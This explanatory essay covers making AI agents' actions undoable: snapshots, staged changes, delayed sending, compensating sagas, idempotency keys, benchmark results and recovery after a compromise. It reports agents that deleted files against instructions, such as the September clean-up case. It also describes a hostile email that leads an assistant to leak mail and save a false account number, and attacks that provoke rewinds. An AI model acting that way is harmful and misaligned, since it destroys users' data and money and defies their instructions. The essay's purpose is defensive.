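A copy on the same computer is sometimes enough. In *Some things are never truly lost*, Saidi (2026) recounts losing two weeks of work when he deleted a Git branch, a separate line of versions. Claude found the branch in Git's local history, and a single command restored it. But the clean-up script in the September case destroyed the same kind of folder that held this history, so a local copy can be lost along with the work. Replit's *Git disaster recovery* explains that the company, which hosts software projects, avoids this weakness by keeping a separate backup of each project's Git history.

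An agent's session log can also serve as an unplanned backup. Guillemot had no daily backup, but he rebuilt most of his data from session logs, Git and other sources. *How I recovered code that Claude lost* describes a similar rescue, in which the log contained the text of every file Claude had written or read. Most of the files were recovered after a few hours, but not their Git history. A log that stores only references to messages, to protect the user's privacy, would be much less useful for recovery.

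When an agent deletes the wrong thing, the AkitaOnRails blogger first suspects the user's instructions. He used coding agents almost every day for five months, the last two entirely without approvals, and never lost a file he hadn't asked them to delete. But one skilled user's experience is weak evidence about rare errors, and vague instructions don't explain the September case, where the developer had told Claude to leave the originals alone. The blogger thinks it's more important to ask why one wrong command should be able to cause permanent loss.

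### Which actions the user can undo

Files are the easy case. For a payment or an email, undoing the action may need somebody else's cooperation. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set out three conditions for restoring exactly what was there before:

- a full record of the earlier state exists
- the person responsible can write that state back without anybody else's help
- no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change

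A completed payment fails the second condition because the money is in another person's account. An email to an outsider fails the third even if the user deletes it from the server.

The table applies this to a personal assistant's typical actions. Time limits vary between services, and the 30-day limit for deleted files comes from Apple's *Recover deleted files on iCloud.com*.

| Action | How to undo it | Time limit | What may remain |
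|---|---|---|---|
| File edit | Restore an earlier version or a snapshot | 24 hours for a Mac's hourly local snapshots; longer for most backups | Newer edits may disappear in the restore |
| Archiving | Move the message back to the inbox | None while the message exists | A deadline or warning that the user missed |
| Deletion | Restore from the trash or a backup | 30 days in iCloud Drive, unless someone removes the file permanently | Loss of anything newer than the backup |
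| Sent message | Cancel it before it leaves; afterwards, send a correction | The length of any sending delay | The recipient may have read it |
| Payment | Cancel it before the bank sends it; afterwards, ask for the money back | Often seconds for an instant transfer | Fees, or the whole loss if the money is gone |
| Password change | Reset it through a recovery address or phone | As long as the user still controls one of them | Anything someone did in the account meanwhile |
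| Disclosure | None, though the user can replace a disclosed password or key | None | The recipient still knows it |

A table like this can't settle every case. Waghmare and Sufi's software uses the details of a tool call, as well as the tool's name, to sort it into one of five classes, from R0 for calls that only read to R4 for disclosures and calls it doesn't recognise. They classified 536 real tools with AI assistance, and Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings an AI had proposed. Only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the originals. He rated the effects of 67 tools as harder to undo than the original ratings had, partly because it is unclear whether to count notifications that a change sends to other people.

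They also replayed 2,158 recorded runs to see when the classes would have made an assistant ask for approval. The software would have required approval before all 29 identifiable attack actions, compared with 18 under a simple rule that requires approval before any change. All 11 extra cases came from treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak. In harmless runs, the software would have required approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 under the simple rule, so sorting actions by reversibility didn't reduce interruptions here.

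An undo button can mislead users, who could reasonably assume that it reverses everything the assistant did. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for assistants that operate apps through the screen, previews what a rollback will restore and marks the effects it can't reverse. For the running task, the preview might show that the newsletters will return to the inbox but that £184 will stay with the payee.

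### Snapshots and staged changes

A snapshot is a saved copy of the state of files or a system, to which the user can return. Modern file systems can create one almost instantly with a technique called copy-on-write, which AkitaOnRails explains for Btrfs, a Linux file system. When a program changes a file, Btrfs writes the new version to an unused part of the disk and leaves the old version where it was. A snapshot therefore only has to save the list of where everything is, and it takes up space only as files change.

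If an assistant then deletes a folder, the folder disappears from the current list, but the snapshot still points to its contents. The user can open the snapshot like an ordinary folder and copy the files back. With Time Machine on, macOS also takes a local snapshot every hour and keeps it for 24 hours. These snapshots would probably have saved most of Shumer's files, but someone who notices a loss after a weekend away needs a copy that is kept longer.

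Snapshots on the same disk as the files are lost if the disk fails, so the setup described in AkitaOnRails also copies files to a separate storage device every night. The separate copy also protects against an assistant with administrator rights, which may be able to delete local snapshots.

Restoring a snapshot can erase good edits made after it was taken. Suppose an assistant damages the household budget at ten o'clock, and the user's partner adds the plumber's bill to it at eleven. Restoring the nine o'clock snapshot repairs the damage but also removes the bill. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests with small text files, restoring the whole file erased the later edits every time. Merging the versions kept later edits that were in a separate paragraph, but left overlapping edits for a person to sort out. Software should at least check whether a file has changed since the assistant's edit, and ask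 before overwriting anything newer.

Staged changes avoid this problem by leaving the real files unchanged until the user confirms. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) describes a design in which the software holds file changes in memory until then, and only afterward writes them to disk. An assistant renaming 40 invoices would first show the user a list of old and new names, and if the user rejected it, there would be nothing to repair. Until the user confirms, later steps of the task have to work with the staged names, which complicates the software. The user also has to come back to confirm.

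*Parallax* (2026) is less intrusive. It automatically saves the current state before any destructive action, so the assistant can keep working and the user gets involved only if something goes wrong. Saved states help only with things the software controls, so *Parallax* recommends human approval for emails and other outside actions.

### Trash folders and delayed sending

The simplest protection against deletion is an assistant that can't permanently delete anything. The mail connector can offer "move to trash" and leave out permanent deletion and emptying the trash. If the assistant trashes the school's messages, the user can restore them until the service permanently deletes them.

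Files need more care because a program can delete them without using the trash, and terminal commands like the ones Davidov's agent ran always do. Even if the model is told to use the trash, a script it writes can still delete files directly. The sandbox has to intercept all deletions, whichever program makes them, and move the files to a holding folder. This uses disk space, and a user who wants to permanently delete a document has to do it by hand.

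Delayed sending gives the user time to cancel an assistant's email. The software holds the message in a queue for, say, ten minutes before sending it. Some mail services already offer a delay of a few seconds, which is enough to catch one's own typing error but too short to review an assistant's work. The queue has to be outside the model's control, and the stop button has to cancel every message in it.

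An assistant paying a plumber's invoice could schedule the payment for the next morning and notify the user today. The delay does little harm when the invoice is due in two weeks, but it would make the assistant useless for confirming a dinner reservation in the next five minutes. A delay also helps only if the user reads the notification before it ends, so a ten-minute delay on an email scheduled for three in the morning is unlikely to help.

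### Compensating actions

When the software can't restore the earlier state, it can still take a compensating action, which offsets the original action without erasing it. The usual example is a refund, which returns the user's money but leaves both the charge and the refund on the statement.

In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described a method for doing this systematically, called a saga, which *POLAR* (2026) credits as the basis of several recent undo systems for agents. A saga splits a long job into steps *T*<sub>1</sub>, *T*<sub>2</sub>, …, *T<sub>n</sub>*, and each step has a compensating action *C*<sub>1</sub>, *C*<sub>2</sub> and so on. If the job fails after step *j*, the software runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse:

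*T*<sub>1</sub>, *T*<sub>2</sub>, …, *T<sub>j</sub>*, *C<sub>j</sub>*, …, *C*<sub>2</sub>, *C*<sub>1</sub>

Suppose the boiler breaks again and the assistant books the plumber, pays a £50 deposit and then finds that it can't move the user's meeting. It undoes its steps in reverse order, first asking for the deposit back and then cancelling the visit, because later steps often depend on earlier ones. If it cancelled the visit first, the plumber's website might no longer show a deposit to refund.

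Some effects can remain after a saga is undone. For example, the plumber may have turned down another customer, or he may charge a cancellation fee. A compensating action can also fail. If the plumber refuses the refund, the software should tell the user instead of repeating the request indefinitely. It helps to leave the step that is hardest to undo until last. If the assistant had moved the meeting before paying the deposit, it would not have needed a refund.

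### How a retry avoids a second payment

If the bank's reply to a payment request is lost, the assistant may pay again. An idempotency key, which stays the same on every retry, prevents this if the bank makes the first payment and stores the key with the result as a single operation, so that it can't do one without the other. When the connector repeats the request, the bank finds the key, skips the payment and sends back the stored result.

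The protection depends on when the connector creates a new key. If it creates one for every tool call, and the model tries to pay the same invoice again an hour later, the bank treats the request as a new payment and sends another £184. A better key is based on the payee and invoice number, which stay the same across attempts. A key based on the payee and amount would block next month's bill for the same sum. The bank should also reject any request that reuses a key with different details, and keep each key for longer than the assistant might keep retrying.

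*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how agents perform when a server carries out an action but its reply is lost. The study used 12 simulated workflows, including a wire transfer and a subscription renewal, and paired each run that had a fault with an identical fault-free run. Agents completed 83.5 per cent of the fault-free runs. When they could complete a task without the fault, they recovered from the lost reply only 46.7 per cent of the time.

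With simple retries, 53.3 per cent of runs produced a duplicate. Idempotency keys reduced this only to 45.4 per cent, because three of the 12 simulated services checked them. On those three, which included the wire transfer and the renewal, every capable run recovered and none produced a duplicate. Without keys, the agents duplicated the wire transfer in 35 per cent of runs and the renewal in 60 per cent.

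The main study used two small open-weight models, so the rates probably don't describe a current product. Tests with two commercial models also showed a gap between doing the task and recovering from a fault, however. The result about keys depends much less on the model, because the server refuses the second payment. Keys helped little when a fault occurred halfway through an operation with several parts. The assistant then has to find out which parts succeeded before it does anything else.

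### Undo systems built for agents

*GoEX* (2024) proposed that people check an agent's actions after they run rather than before. Checking afterwards is easier when the result is visible, since most people can judge a tidied folder better than the script that will tidy it. The paper combined undo with damage confinement, which limits the harm an action can do if nobody can reverse it. It presented the approach as a design and open research questions.

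Later systems differ mostly in how they produce the undo steps. SagaLLM (2025) has a language model write the compensating actions while it plans the job. STRATUS has a separate undo agent that keeps a stack of completed actions and reverses the most recent first. POLAR derives the recovery steps from a formal description of how actions relate to one another and shows the user these steps before they approve anything. A user who sees that reversing a payment requires the payee to agree to a refund might check the account number more carefully.

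*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes software that handles recovery without the model. The software records key events in a transaction log and, when a task becomes impossible to finish, runs the compensating actions in reverse order. The tests included tasks in which a late step failed and the agent had to undo several successful ones. On complex problems, RAC was faster than systems in which a model plans the recovery, and about 1.5 to 8 times more efficient in its use of text. These results measure the time and text that recovery takes, not how often everything is restored.

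Other projects rewind the assistant itself. *Revisable by Design* (2026) observes that software can always return the model to an earlier point by cutting text from its context window, but can reverse only some of the changes made outside the window. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) notes that correcting a model's beliefs doesn't repair files it has already changed. *AgentRewind* (2026) therefore restores the context and the environment together, and keeps notes from the failed attempt so that the agent doesn't repeat it.

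Rewinding an assistant is risky once it has acted on the outside world. Suppose the software saves the assistant's state at 10:40, the bank pays the plumber at 10:42, and a crash at 10:43 sends the assistant back to the saved state. Its context has no record of the payment, so it pays again, and if the connector generates a new key, the bank treats the request as a new payment. The rewind can also restore a one-time approval that the assistant has already used. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), research on a system called ACRFence shows that attackers can provoke such rewinds. The system prevents the damage by keeping a separate record of irreversible effects and checking it after every restore.

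*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also describes Planarian, which takes snapshots of local files and records a compensating action for each remote change. A third design queues outgoing actions, rejecting outdated ones and sending each of the others only once. With all of these designs, someone still has to check what has already reached outside services. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of assistants that run continuously, found that only 27 of the 435 works it examined included a way to roll back changes.

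### After a compromise

Undo tools deal with known mistakes, but after an attack the user doesn't yet know what happened, and the attacker may still have access. Suppose a hostile email has made the assistant forward private mail to a stranger and save a false account number for the plumber, and the assistant has since sent a payment to that account. The user should respond in roughly this order.

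1. **Stop the assistant.** Use the stop button, and check that scheduled and background runs have stopped as well.
2. **Revoke its access.** Remove the assistant from the list of connected apps in each account, sign out all sessions, and change any password or key that the assistant could read. Do this from a device the assistant doesn't control.
3. **Preserve the logs.** Copy the audit log, the assistant's long-term memory and the hostile email before deleting or resetting anything.
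4. **Assess the exposure.** List what the assistant read, what it sent and to whom, and which accounts it could have entered.
5. **Restore what is restorable.** Recover files and messages, and reverse changed settings.
6. **Clear the poisoned memory.** Remove the false entry and anything the assistant derived from it, along with any suspicious skill.
7. **Tell those affected.** This includes anyone whose messages the stranger received.

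The user should call the bank as soon as the assistant has stopped, even if that step comes later in the list. Banks have a better chance of recovering a transfer while the money is still in the receiving account.

Access should be revoked before cleanup begins, though people are often tempted to clean up first. In *Recovering When an AI Coding Agent Breaks Something*, ludoonus warns programmers against spending an hour removing a leaked key from their project's history while the key still works. The guide promotes a handbook, but its reasoning is sound. Deleting a hostile email does not stop an attacker from using a token they have already copied.

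The user has to save the logs before starting repairs, because repairs can destroy evidence. Resetting a cloud assistant's computer may remove a malicious program, but it can also erase the only record of which files that program opened. If the log is missing or incomplete, the user has to assume that the attacker saw everything the assistant's access tokens allowed it to read. If that includes a mailbox, the user may have to replace every password and document number in it.

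Restoring an account includes looking for changes that outlast the assistant's access. An attacker may have used the assistant to create a forwarding rule, which makes the mail service send a copy of each new message to another address. The rule keeps working after the user revokes every token because the mail service runs it. Recovery addresses, trusted devices and saved bank payees need the same check.

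The assistant should stay off until its memory is clean, or it may use the false account number again. Restoring a backup can also bring back a poisoned entry, so the user needs to know when the assistant first saved it. *Always-On Agents* recommends linking every outside action to the memory entries that led to it. A search for the false account number would then list each payment that relied on it. Without these links, the user has to check every payment since the hostile email arrived.

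The people in the forwarded messages can protect themselves only if they know about the exposure. A useful notice includes what the stranger received, when, and what the person notified should do. The plumber, for instance, should hear that someone is sending invoices in his name, because other customers may have received them too. If the mailbox belongs to a business in the EU, the business generally has 72 hours after discovering the breach to report it to the data protection regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.
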